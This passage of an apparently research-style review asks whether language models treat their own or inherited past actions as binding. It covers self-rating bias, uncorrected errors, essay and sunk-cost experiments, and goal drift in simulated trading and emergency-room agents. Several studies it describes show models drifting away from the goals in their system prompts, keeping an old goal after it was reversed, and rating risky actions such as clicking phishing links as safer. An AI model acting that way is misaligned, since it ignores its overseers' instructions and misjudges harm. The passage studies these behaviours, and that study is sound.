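There were also exceptions, in which models were lenient about actions they had never chosen. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports results for 65 high-risk computer scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. The researchers wrote the risky action into the conversation as if the model had taken it. On a hundred-point scale, the average risk rating fell from 82 to 61 when they asked for it in a later turn, and by 15.6 points when the model gave it in the same turn as the action.

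This drop may not reflect ownership. In the baseline, the model was asked about an action that nobody had yet taken, while in the other formats the action was already done. A model may infer that a careful assistant would not have clicked unless the link was safer than it looked, which would show trust in the assistant's judgment rather than loyalty to itself. The researchers also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had acted, or substituted a safer action. Those are probably the cases in which the model was not persuaded by the action's position in the conversation, so leaving them out may have made the average effect look larger.

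The results for essays are harder to interpret. Khullar and colleagues report that models more often softened than hardened their judgment of a harmful essay when it appeared to be their own, even though the essays were identical across formats. Yet their table of average shifts labels seven of the ten models as harsher on themselves. Both can be true if shifts toward harsher judgment were rarer but larger. Alternatively, the table may have its signs reversed.

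### Favouring one's own style is something else

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own texts over those of others. A test of self-preference compares different texts, so a model may prefer its own because they are better. Self-attribution bias concerns a single text, whose quality stays the same when it is moved from one turn to another.

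In the part of their study without labels, Chae and colleagues showed that raw self-preference can be misleading. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, rating its own at 4.88 and the others at 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the estimated preference was effectively zero (0.003 points). The researchers also report that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) traces roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

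A successor might similarly follow its predecessor's note because the note is good or written in a familiar style, and both reasons would still apply if the note were attributed to someone else.

### Errors that models leave in their own text

Where a mistake appears also affects whether a model corrects it unprompted. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed each wrong statement either in the user's turn or at the start of the assistant's answer. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the text continues "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's turn, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in the assistant's.

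Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that is lost in the assistant's turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A hypothetical model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 28% of the time after the same error in its own turn, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The measured average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. The models evidently could correct these errors, since they did so when the errors came from the user.

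The models had written none of the injected errors, so position was enough to produce the blind spot without real authorship, unlike in most of Khullar's grid. This is probably because the tasks differed. Tsui's models were in the middle of an answer and would have had to interrupt themselves to make a correction, while Khullar's were directly asked for a rating. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely contain words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without changing who appeared to have written the error. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none. These results look more like a habit of finishing an answer smoothly than a defence of one's own work. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because the design cannot separate a text's apparent author from its place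 in the conversation.

Tsui also tested errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest wherever they appeared, so this range is a minimum.

Failing to volunteer a correction is also different from refusing one. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four smaller models write texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters, and used a program to find drafts that broke a rule and edits that fixed them. They then offered each edit to the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, and to a different model in a new conversation. Models rejected 15.3% of these good edits when the draft was their own and 20.4% when it was another model's. The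 difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there was no sign that models defended their own drafts. In a small pilot where only a label identified the draft's author, models accepted 44.3% of good edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of edits to a draft by another AI.

The main weakness is the choice of comparison. The other models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, so an author could look open-minded just because it was compared with a strict model. Offering the edit to a fresh instance of the author's own model would have been a fairer test. Still, the models accepted about 85% of the corrections, even though they had written the text themselves and it appeared in their own earlier turns, as on the diagonal of Khullar's grid.

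### From a lenient rating to an adopted aim

A model can rate a past action highly without adopting the aim behind it. A successor could, for example, think highly of its predecessor's date-handling code and still delete parse_date. Leniency could still help an aim survive indirectly, because a committed agent reconsiders an aim when it finds a reason to, and an agent that underrates the faults in its own work will find fewer reasons. Suppose that keeping the old interface has filled the program with awkward workarounds. A successor that rates them as acceptable may never consider whether the interface is worth keeping. None of these experiments followed a model from a lenient rating to a later decision. Guey and Bougault found that authors readily accepted edits, which suggests that the link is weak, at least once somebody proposes a specific change.

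The position of a handoff note makes the effect less likely still. A note usually reaches the successor in a user turn or as a file that a tool returns. In the user's turn, Khullar and colleagues found little leniency toward a model's own patches, with or without a label. They did not test text in a tool result. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) points the same way, since a model reviewed its work better in a fresh session than by reviewing it repeatedly in the session that had produced it. (That comparison also changed the language of the review, so the fresh session may not deserve all the credit.)

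Some agent systems reproduce the conditions on the diagonal, where a model reads its own text in an assistant turn. OpenCode does this when it puts its summary in an assistant message and the model that wrote the summary continues the work. If self-attribution bias affects a model's aims at all, as well as its ratings, it should be more likely to appear there than when the model reads a file in a directory called "your memory". It should be weakest in Codex, which places the summary in a user turn and attributes it to another language model. Khullar and colleagues did not study summarised conversations, so these are predictions.

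## Whether an earlier act binds more when the model chose it: essays and investments

A handoff note can record both an aim and how it came about. One earlier instance may have decided for itself to keep an old interface working, while another did so because the user insisted. An act tends to bind people more afterwards if they chose it than if they were ordered to do it. Researchers have tried two of the classic human experiments on language models, one with essays and one with investments, and the results seem to point in opposite directions.

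### The human findings

In an induced-compliance experiment, a researcher gets someone to argue for a position they oppose. For example, a person who dislikes single-payer healthcare agrees, as a favour, to write an essay supporting it, and afterwards tends to view the policy more favourably. If the researcher ordered them to write the essay, the shift is smaller or doesn't happen.

Psychologists disagree about why. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) sets out the main theories. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when what they think clashes with what they have done, and that they change their opinion to end the discomfort. An order removes the clash by giving them an excuse. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't rely on discomfort, holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they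 do. They learn little about their attitudes from an act done under orders. Bem's theory fits a successor rather well, because a successor has only the record to learn from.

The investment finding is about escalation of commitment, putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In 1976 Barry Staw had people invest a company's money in two stages. They gave the most to a failing division when they had made the first investment in it themselves.

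### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. Their second study used 900 separate conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin, against him or, as a control, about the normal distribution. In half the conversations, the researchers ordered it to write the essay, ending the prompt with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." In the other half, they told it that it could "freely choose", but for the Putin essays they added that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. The choice was therefore nominal, as it usually is in the human version of the experiment.

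The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay. They asked four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he is, each in a separate branch of the conversation and answered on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average ratings in standardised form, where 0 is the average over all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above it.

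| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |
| Gap as Cohen's d | 3.229 | 4.179 |

Cohen's d expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the spread within the groups:

d = (M_for − M_against) / s, where s = √((s_for² + s_against²) / 2)

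M is a group's average, and s_for and s_against are the two groups' standard deviations. For the chosen essays, s is 0.556, so d = 2.322 / 0.556 = 4.18. With d this large, the two sets of ratings barely overlap.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of human research, but the comparison is shaky. Ratings from repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than people's opinions of Putin, and a small spread makes the effect size d large even when the ratings haven't moved far. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports the raw difference, with GPT-4o rating Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one. That is still a large shift for a model told to disregard what it had just written.

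The nominal choice accounted for about a quarter of the gap. The rest was there even when GPT-4o was told which essay to write, a condition in which people's views usually shift little. The researchers accept that this part may simply come from having a one-sided text in the context.

The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it was free to choose, and so persuaded itself more. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 Putin essays for clarity, slant and similar qualities, and adjusting for its ratings did not notably shrink the effect of choice. According to Harvard, the researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

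### Is it only the text?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, raise two objections. First, everything a language model does depends on the text in its context, so no experiment could rule out a "context effect" as a rival explanation. Second, models also respond strongly to arbitrary changes of wording, and nobody explains those responses by a self. The prompts in the Putin study give the second objection some support, because they differed in more than whether the model had a free choice. In one, the researchers insisted, and in the other they talked about which essays they still lacked.

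Cummins and colleagues' second objection is that if the act of writing persuaded GPT-4o, the model must treat its own text differently from a user's. They therefore repeated the first Putin study, which had no ordered condition, three times. In each repetition, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with a tag crediting the essay to the model or to the user. In all three, the ratings followed the essay's slant whether it was presented as the model's or the user's.

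This result is useful for understanding handoff notes because it shows that a text can change a model's stated opinion even when the text is not the model's own. It doesn't settle whether attribution matters, since an effect that appears in every condition could still be larger in some than in others. Cummins and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison between ordered and chosen essays, so their experiments cannot explain why choice widened the gap.

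In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and had said that this does not show sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

Both sides seem to me to be arguing past a fairly simple possibility.

Text in the context could affect a model differently depending on whether the model chose to write it, though Lehr and colleagues assumed otherwise. A model that predicts how a conversation continues can use the whole conversation, including the words "freely choose". Someone who praises Putin when free to do otherwise probably likes him more than someone who praises him under orders, and a model that has learned this about people would continue the two conversations differently. This explanation is close to Bem's theory and requires neither discomfort nor a self. It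 would also apply to notes. "I decided to keep the old interface" might bind a successor more than "I was told to keep the old interface", even if the successor thought somebody else had written the note.

### The same judgment with three authors

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) later tested the authorship question more directly and on newer models. Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with an invented previous answer, at a different point on the scale, attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the invented answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original preference.

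GPT-4o adopted the answer 91% of the time when the line attributed it to GPT-4o, 44% when the line attributed it to the user, and 17% when the line attributed it to another AI. Attributing the answer to GPT-4o rather than another AI therefore raised adoption by 74 percentage points, though the test involved a judgment, not an aim. The result also counts against the claim that GPT-4o doesn't distinguish its own statements from a user's, although the distinction came entirely from words in the prompt, as Cummins and colleagues would point out.

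Newer models were much less affected. In the five that Wang and Koch class as newer, the gap between "self" and "another AI" ranged from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. GPT-4o, the subject of the Putin study, may therefore have been unusually easy to bind to its earlier acts.

The wording also mattered. On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch tested the word "your" and the opening "Note that" together and separately. GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 80.6% of the time with both, 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with "Note that" alone and 10.8% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised adoption from 10.0% to 35.8%, while GPT-5.4 hardly responded to any version. A bare heading such as "your notes" might therefore have less effect than a sentence that draws attention to the authorship.

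Wang and Koch then tested whether models kept the planted answer after being shown an argument for their original one. Most models kept it 26% to 47% of the time, and the stated author made no significant difference. Wang and Koch conclude that authorship affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the second test was a fresh call that repeated the planted line and added the counterargument, so the model was not defending a position it remembered taking. Second, the comparison includes only cases in which the model had adopted the answer. When the answer was attributed to another AI, GPT-4o adopted it in only 17% of cases. Those were presumably the answers that were easiest to accept, which it might also keep more often. The model could therefore keep both kinds of answer at the same rate even if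 labelling an answer as its own made it somewhat more likely to keep it.

### Investing after a failure

In Staw's task, unlike the essay experiment, the participant learns how the earlier act turned out. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran 2,000 trials of this task on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. In half of them, o4-mini played a financial executive and put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It was then told that five years had passed and that the division had done well or badly, and it divided another $20 million between the two. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first investment.

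After a bad outcome, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if it had inherited that investment. People show the reverse pattern. After a good outcome, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The two failing-division averages differ by $0.53 million out of $20 million, a d of −0.54, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. As with the Putin ratings, the runs varied little, so a modest difference produced a d of that size. The outcome of the first investment mattered far more than who had made it.

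This contrast is close to the question about notes because a successor also takes over a project and has to decide whether to continue it. A successor told "you wrote this" is in the position of the executive who made the first investment, and one told "another agent wrote this" is in the position of the new hire. If o4-mini were strongly attached to its own earlier decisions, it should have given a larger sum to the division it had picked, but it did not.

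The two roles also differed in other ways. Barkett and colleagues told the executive who had made the first decision that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. They meant this to strengthen the feeling of responsibility, but a model might just as well take it as advice to cut its losses. The new hire was told instead that management had been dissatisfied with the previous leadership, which if anything should have made it give less to the predecessor's division. In addition, o4-mini picked its own division from ten years of financial data, while the predecessor's was picked at random. If o4-mini still favored its pick for the same reasons, that should have raised the sum it gave. These differences make the small reversal hard to interpret, but they don't obviously explain how a large attachment could have gone unnoticed.

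### The executive with a failing division and a divorce

In their fourth study, Barkett and colleagues got the opposite behaviour from the same model. In each of 2,000 trials, o4-mini divided $50 million between two divisions. The prompt cast it as a vice president of finance who had championed one of them for more than two decades. That division was in long decline, while the other was gaining. On average, o4-mini gave the declining division 68.95% of the money, and in 97.45% of trials it gave that division at least 60%.

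This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that telling a model about its past commitments binds it. The model had made no earlier decision, and the prompt told it that it had, as a label on a note might. But the prompt also tied the character's stock options to the declining division, put its job and reputation at risk, and gave it a divorce and a child's college fees to pay. Some of these are reasons to fund the division whether or not the character had championed it. An executive whose options depend on a division's share of the budget may gain from supporting it even if the company loses.

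The prompt also told o4-mini to decide as a leader who faced sunk costs and was concerned about their legacy. A model that plays this role well will probably keep putting money into a failing investment. The result shows that o4-mini can portray escalation when a story calls for it, but not whether it would do the same over its own earlier work.

Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group that could separate these influences. They tested the average against an even split of 50%, but o4-mini does not split the money evenly when it has no such history. In the first study, it gave failing divisions only about a quarter of the money. A usable test would keep the options, the divorce and the fees the same, and change only whether the vice president or a predecessor had championed the division.

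The two other studies by Barkett and colleagues are less useful here. When o4-mini advised another executive after a bad outcome, it never endorsed reinvesting in the failing division, but endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 12.6% of the time, so it may have been reluctant to endorse anything. When two copies of the model decided together, they report that 99.2% of pairs escalated if the copies were equals, compared with 46.2% if one had the final say. The average allocations printed beside those rates are inconsistent with each other, so the contrast is hard to rely on.

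### Tests on later models

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The effect was absent whether or not the prompt named the experiment, in both familiar and invented scenarios, and with every personality the prompt assigned. In humans, past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a project. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

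Bose also shows why famous experiments are hard to run on models whose training data describes them. In a test of conformity, gpt-oss-120B went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never when the prompt described a routine task. The Putin and investment studies closely follow well-known designs, which GPT-4o and o4-mini could have recognised without being told a name. Recognition might have helped GPT-4o reproduce the human pattern, but it cannot easily explain why o4-mini departed from it.

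The closest counterpart to Staw's contrast in tests of 2026 models uses search notes instead of money. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Each model started with a list of earlier searches that had followed a dead end. One version introduced the list as "the work you have done so far", and the other introduced it as the notes of a previous assistant that had worked on the question. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the model switched to a more productive line of search.

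The label had no detectable effect in any model. If models stuck to their own work more than to others', they should have switched more often when they inherited the list from the previous assistant. In nine of the ten models, the two switching rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. The tenth, Qwen3-Next, switched 8 points less often when it inherited the list, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

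This is the only one of these experiments that gives an agent working notes and varies who they are attributed to, so it deserves more weight than the essay or investment experiments. Still, it would probably have missed a small effect. In a related comparison, where the dead-end searches appeared as the model's own earlier tool calls, every model tested except Qwen3-Next still switched in more than 80% of trials, so a label could not have raised the rate much. The notes were also bare lists of searches and results, with no aim or decision included, so they gave a model little to stay committed to.

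### How both results could be true

The essay and investment results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments varied different things. GPT-4o wrote every essay, and only its freedom to choose varied. In the investment task, someone had always chosen the first investment, and what varied was whether that was o4-mini or a predecessor. Both results would follow if an act binds a model more when someone chose it freely, whether or not that was the model itself. In a handoff note, a record of why the predecessor adopted an aim would then matter more than a label saying who the predecessor was.

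The models and tasks differ as well. GPT-4o answers without reasoning at length first, and in Wang and Koch's experiment it was among the models most swayed by the word "your". o4-mini reasons before it answers, and its task gave it future earnings as a standard to reason about. Nobody has run both tasks on both models, so how much of the difference comes from the reasoning is unknown.

Perhaps more important, o4-mini received evidence about its earlier decision, whereas GPT-4o saw nothing after writing the essay to suggest it had been wrong about Putin. GPT-4o showed a similar difference in the change-of-mind experiments, where its choice-supportive bias mostly faded once an adviser disagreed. A bias of this kind would influence a model that has no new evidence and weaken when the model receives some.

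A successor that reads the aim of keeping parse_date has no such evidence at first, so a reminder that it chose this aim could plausibly change its decision. If it later finds that no program calls the function, its situation is more like that of o4-mini looking at five years of losses, and having chosen the aim would probably have very little effect.

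## Taking over a record of actions that pursued another goal

When one model replaces another partway through a job, the software can hand over the whole record, with every decision and tool result in order, not just a note. If the earlier decisions served a different goal from the one in the successor's instructions, the successor has to choose between the two goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with models that traded stocks in a simulation. Several models that had kept to their goal when working alone moved away from it after taking over from a weaker model that had already moved away from it. In a further test, the researchers gave models their own records but reversed the goal in their instructions, and two models kept pursuing the old goal.

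### Profit or low emissions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the simulation to study goal drift, the movement of an agent's actions away from its assigned goal. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, it receives new money and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it uses tools to look up emissions and to trade. The researchers made the fast-growing stocks heavy polluters and the clean stocks slow growers, so no purchase serves both goals.

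The agent then receives emails and news articles that give reasons to pursue the other goal. An agent whose goal is profit might read about contaminated groundwater, while one whose goal is low emissions might hear from a pension fund that is short of money. None of these messages contains an instruction to change goals. Once the agent starts to drift, however, it receives approving messages that encourage it to continue.

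Menon and colleagues measure drift from the contents of the portfolio:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

The aligned budget is the money in stocks that serve the goal in the system prompt. If 80 of 100 units are in those stocks and 20 are in the others, the score is GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × 60/100 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. When all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the other stocks.

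The score depends on everything the agent holds, so it can be high even when every new decision is right. Suppose a successor inherits 300 units in the wrong stocks, puts 10 new units a quarter into the right ones, and sells nothing. After ten quarters it has 100 units in the right stocks and 300 in the wrong ones, for a score of 0.75. Arike and colleagues had scored purchases and failures to sell separately, and found more drift in the failures to sell. A coding agent might similarly leave parse_date where its predecessor put it without aiming to keep the old interface working.

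### Continuing from GPT-4o mini

In the first experiment by Menon and colleagues, the goal was profit and the messages contained arguments for low emissions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted from this goal over 30 quarters. In one run, it noted which stock had the highest expected growth but bought a greener one, citing criticism of the first. Newer models showed almost no drift in the same conditions: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without extended reasoning.

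The researchers then took the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue from it for ten quarters. The system prompt still called for profit. The record stood where the model's own earlier turns would have been, and the researchers describe nothing in the context that told the model otherwise. (Whether models notice such a substitution is a separate question, which *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates.)

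Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning followed the record, and their drift generally increased after they took over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually named profit as the goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. Most models' results varied considerably across the ten runs. All the runs started from the same GPT-4o mini record, so another record might have produced a different ranking.

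It isn't clear whether the models that followed the record did so because the past actions seemed to be their own. After taking over, Qwen wrote of "our commitment to sustainability", which sounds like ownership, but it also mentioned the fund's growing reputation for ethical practices. In the simulation, an agent that has drifted receives praise, so the record probably contained that praise as well as GPT-4o mini's trades. A new manager who believed the praise might continue the policy without feeling responsible for it.

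In a second version, the system prompt itself told the agent to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then switch immediately to profit. GPT-4o mini traded through the emissions phase, which lasted 16 or 32 quarters, and for ten quarters after it. By the time a newer model took over, profit was clearly the right goal. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters when the emissions phase had lasted 16 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32.

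Most of the other models followed the new goal of profit when they spent new money, but didn't sell the green stocks they had inherited. Qwen did the same when it had worked through the first phase itself. It called two of its holdings a drag on returns, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing investments. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but keeping the stocks is weak evidence that these models had adopted the goal of low emissions, because a model with that goal would not have spent its new money on polluters.

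### The same test in an emergency room

Inherited records had less influence in a second simulation. The agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room under a system prompt that required insured patients to go first, however ill the others were. It also received messages about deaths and bad publicity, meant to pressure it into putting the sickest first instead. Menon and colleagues paired each insured patient with each uninsured one and measured drift as the share of pairs in which the uninsured patient was ahead. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other is last, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.5.

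When newer models took over a GPT-4o mini record produced under this pressure, only Qwen still drifted notably. In the version with a temporary change of goal, only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. The researchers ran each hospital experiment five times and each trading experiment ten times.

They suggest that the models recovered easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and that shorter records or the models' own values may also have helped. Values seem an unlikely explanation, since the models had to return to a policy of making uninsured patients wait. A better explanation seems to be that there was less left to undo, because patients leave the queue as doctors see them, whereas an unsold stock stays in the portfolio and keeps the score high.

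The hospital results suggest that a record's influence depends heavily on the task, but long records are a problem for more than just simulated traders. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found drift in coding agents and identified accumulated context as one likely factor, along with outside pressure and how well an instruction fits the model's values.

### Reversing the goal behind a model's own record

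None of the newer models in the takeover experiments had made the trades they inherited. Menon and colleagues expected a model's own record to influence it more, because earlier research had suggested that models can recognise and favour text they have written. To test this, they had each model trade for 15 quarters with profit as its goal, then changed the goal to minimising emissions and had it continue for ten more quarters.

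They edited the original system prompt and added no message announcing the change. Anyone reading the context afterwards would think that the agent had been told at the start to minimise emissions and had then spent almost four years buying oil stocks. The outside pressure also changed, from messages favouring the environment in the first phase to messages favouring profit. The new system prompt therefore conflicted with both the record and the incoming messages.

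The researchers counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the *profit* goal was above 0.8 over the last ten quarters. This threshold is strict, because a model that moved all its money two quarters late would average exactly 0.8 and count as failing to switch. The strictness probably made little difference, since models almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly.

The GPT models and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched reliably and immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

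The researchers could not tell whether these two models had missed the new goal or had seen it and chosen to continue as before. One excerpt from Claude without reasoning looks more like a missed goal. Claude ranked the available stocks by growth, noted that it already held the best three, and split the quarter's budget between the top two. It did not mention emissions or argue that profit should come first.

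This behaviour doesn't fit the earlier definition of a commitment very well, because a contrary instruction in the system prompt is about as good a reason to reconsider as an agent can get. A model that carries on anyway either missed this reason or is more rigid than a commitment requires.

With reasoning, Claude noticed the conflict, exclaimed that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all its high-emission stocks. It was wrong about the past, because it had followed its instructions for all 15 quarters. But it accepted the trades as its own and still dropped the goal behind them, so a model can treat past actions as its own without treating their aim as a commitment. In this run, accepting the trades as its own seems to have made Claude more eager to correct them.

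Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning followed GPT-4o mini's record but abandoned its own, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models favour their own earlier actions. However, the GPT-4o mini record was twice as long, and the goals in the two tests were reversed. For Gemini, following that record and abandoning its own both meant favouring low emissions, so a mild preference for low emissions would explain both results.

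Other models show some evidence of such a preference. With a plain system prompt, the four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted further when their goal was profit (scores of 0.51 to 0.93, on a slightly different measure) than when it was low emissions (0.25 to 0.37). Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the environmental messages were more persuasive. But a preference for low emissions cannot explain why Qwen and Claude kept pursuing profit.

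### Copying the pattern

The explanation with the most support is the tendency, mentioned earlier, to continue a text in the way it began.

Arike and colleagues tested what causes goal drift in agents that had spent a first phase pursuing a temporary goal. They first replaced that phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages and replaced everything from the agent and its tools with random strings. Agents drifted more when the record contained more of these strings. Random strings express no goal, so loyalty to a goal cannot explain this result. But an agent that copies them also cannot trade, and failing to invest counts as drift. The test therefore shows that agents copy the form of a record, and gives only indirect evidence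 about whether they copy its goal. The models that drifted most in this test also tended to drift most in the original one, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues also exchanged records between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that drifted least, and GPT-4o mini, the one that drifted most. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude's record than when it continued its own. Claude never bought the wrong stocks after its own records but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. The differences were usually not significant, and a large gap between the models remained whichever record they continued. A record's content could apparently influence a model whether or not the model had written it. The researchers designed the exchange to test whether Claude's reasoning about the goal helped it keep to that goal, and such reasoning could help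 any model that reads it.

Simple arithmetic gives a clearer demonstration. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with assigned numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. The models had not made these errors themselves and had no reason to stick to a wrong sum.

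The errors did not affect models that reasoned at length before answering, which matches the difference between the two versions of Claude in the reversal test. Extended reasoning may help by giving a model a chance to return to its instructions before it acts. But writing out an analysis was not enough by itself. All the trading agents were prompted to reason out loud, and Claude without extended reasoning did so while pursuing the wrong goal.

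In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this copying inside models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces a new one. When producing each part of a new response, models gave disproportionate weight to the corresponding part of earlier responses. As the record grew, they gave more weight to their earlier responses and less to the system prompt. Periodically deleting most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Replacing the deleted history with summaries gave almost the same score, 68.8, so the benefit seems to have come from removing the old turns. This supports the earlier point that a short handoff note contains little to copy.

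A trading record contains the model's statements as well as its purchases. In the first experiment, Qwen wrote that its "sole objective remains profit maximization" while it resisted the environmental messages. If it wrote similar things in the reversal test, its record would have contained up to 15 quarters of statements that its goal was profit. As Bem's theory would suggest, a model could take its goal from such statements without any wish to be consistent. At the end of their hardest test, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what goal it was generally following. In most runs, GPT-4o mini named a goal that differed at least partly from the one in its system prompt, which would fit this explanation.

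### Unclear instructions and weak authority

Some of the apparent drift came from ambiguity in the instructions. The original system prompt told agents to use all of their quarterly budget but didn't cover money already invested. Menon and colleagues added a sentence to cover it and compared the two versions when models took over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-5-mini improved greatly with the clearer prompt, going from imperfect to consistent recovery. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the results of the reversal test, where the new prompt presumably stated that the agent's only goal was to minimise emissions.

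Some models may give too little priority to system prompts in general. To test this, the researchers gave agents the profit goal in the system prompt, followed by a user message telling them to minimise emissions, and applied no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen followed it the next most often. Claude without reasoning and both versions of Gemini usually obeyed the user.

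These rankings do not match the results of the reversal test. Qwen was better than most at putting the system prompt above a user's instruction, yet it failed to follow the system prompt when its own record conflicted with it. Gemini showed the reverse pattern. Weak priority for the system prompt could help explain Claude's behaviour when it ran without reasoning, but not Qwen's. A record of past actions evidently influences some models in a way that a direct instruction does not.

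### The missing comparison

That influence could still include some loyalty to the model's own earlier choices. The reversal test cannot rule this out, because it has no condition in which the same record belongs to somebody else. The takeover experiments cannot serve as that condition, because they used a different record and goal.

The missing test would need only two versions of the prompt after the 15 quarters, one with the statement "you made these trades" and the other with the statement that a different manager made them and has now left. Everything else, including the turns in which the trades appear, would stay the same. If Qwen and Claude kept pursuing profit equally often in both versions, loyalty would not be needed to explain why they persist. If they switched more readily after the other manager's trades, the difference would be an effect of attribution on whether they keep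 a goal.

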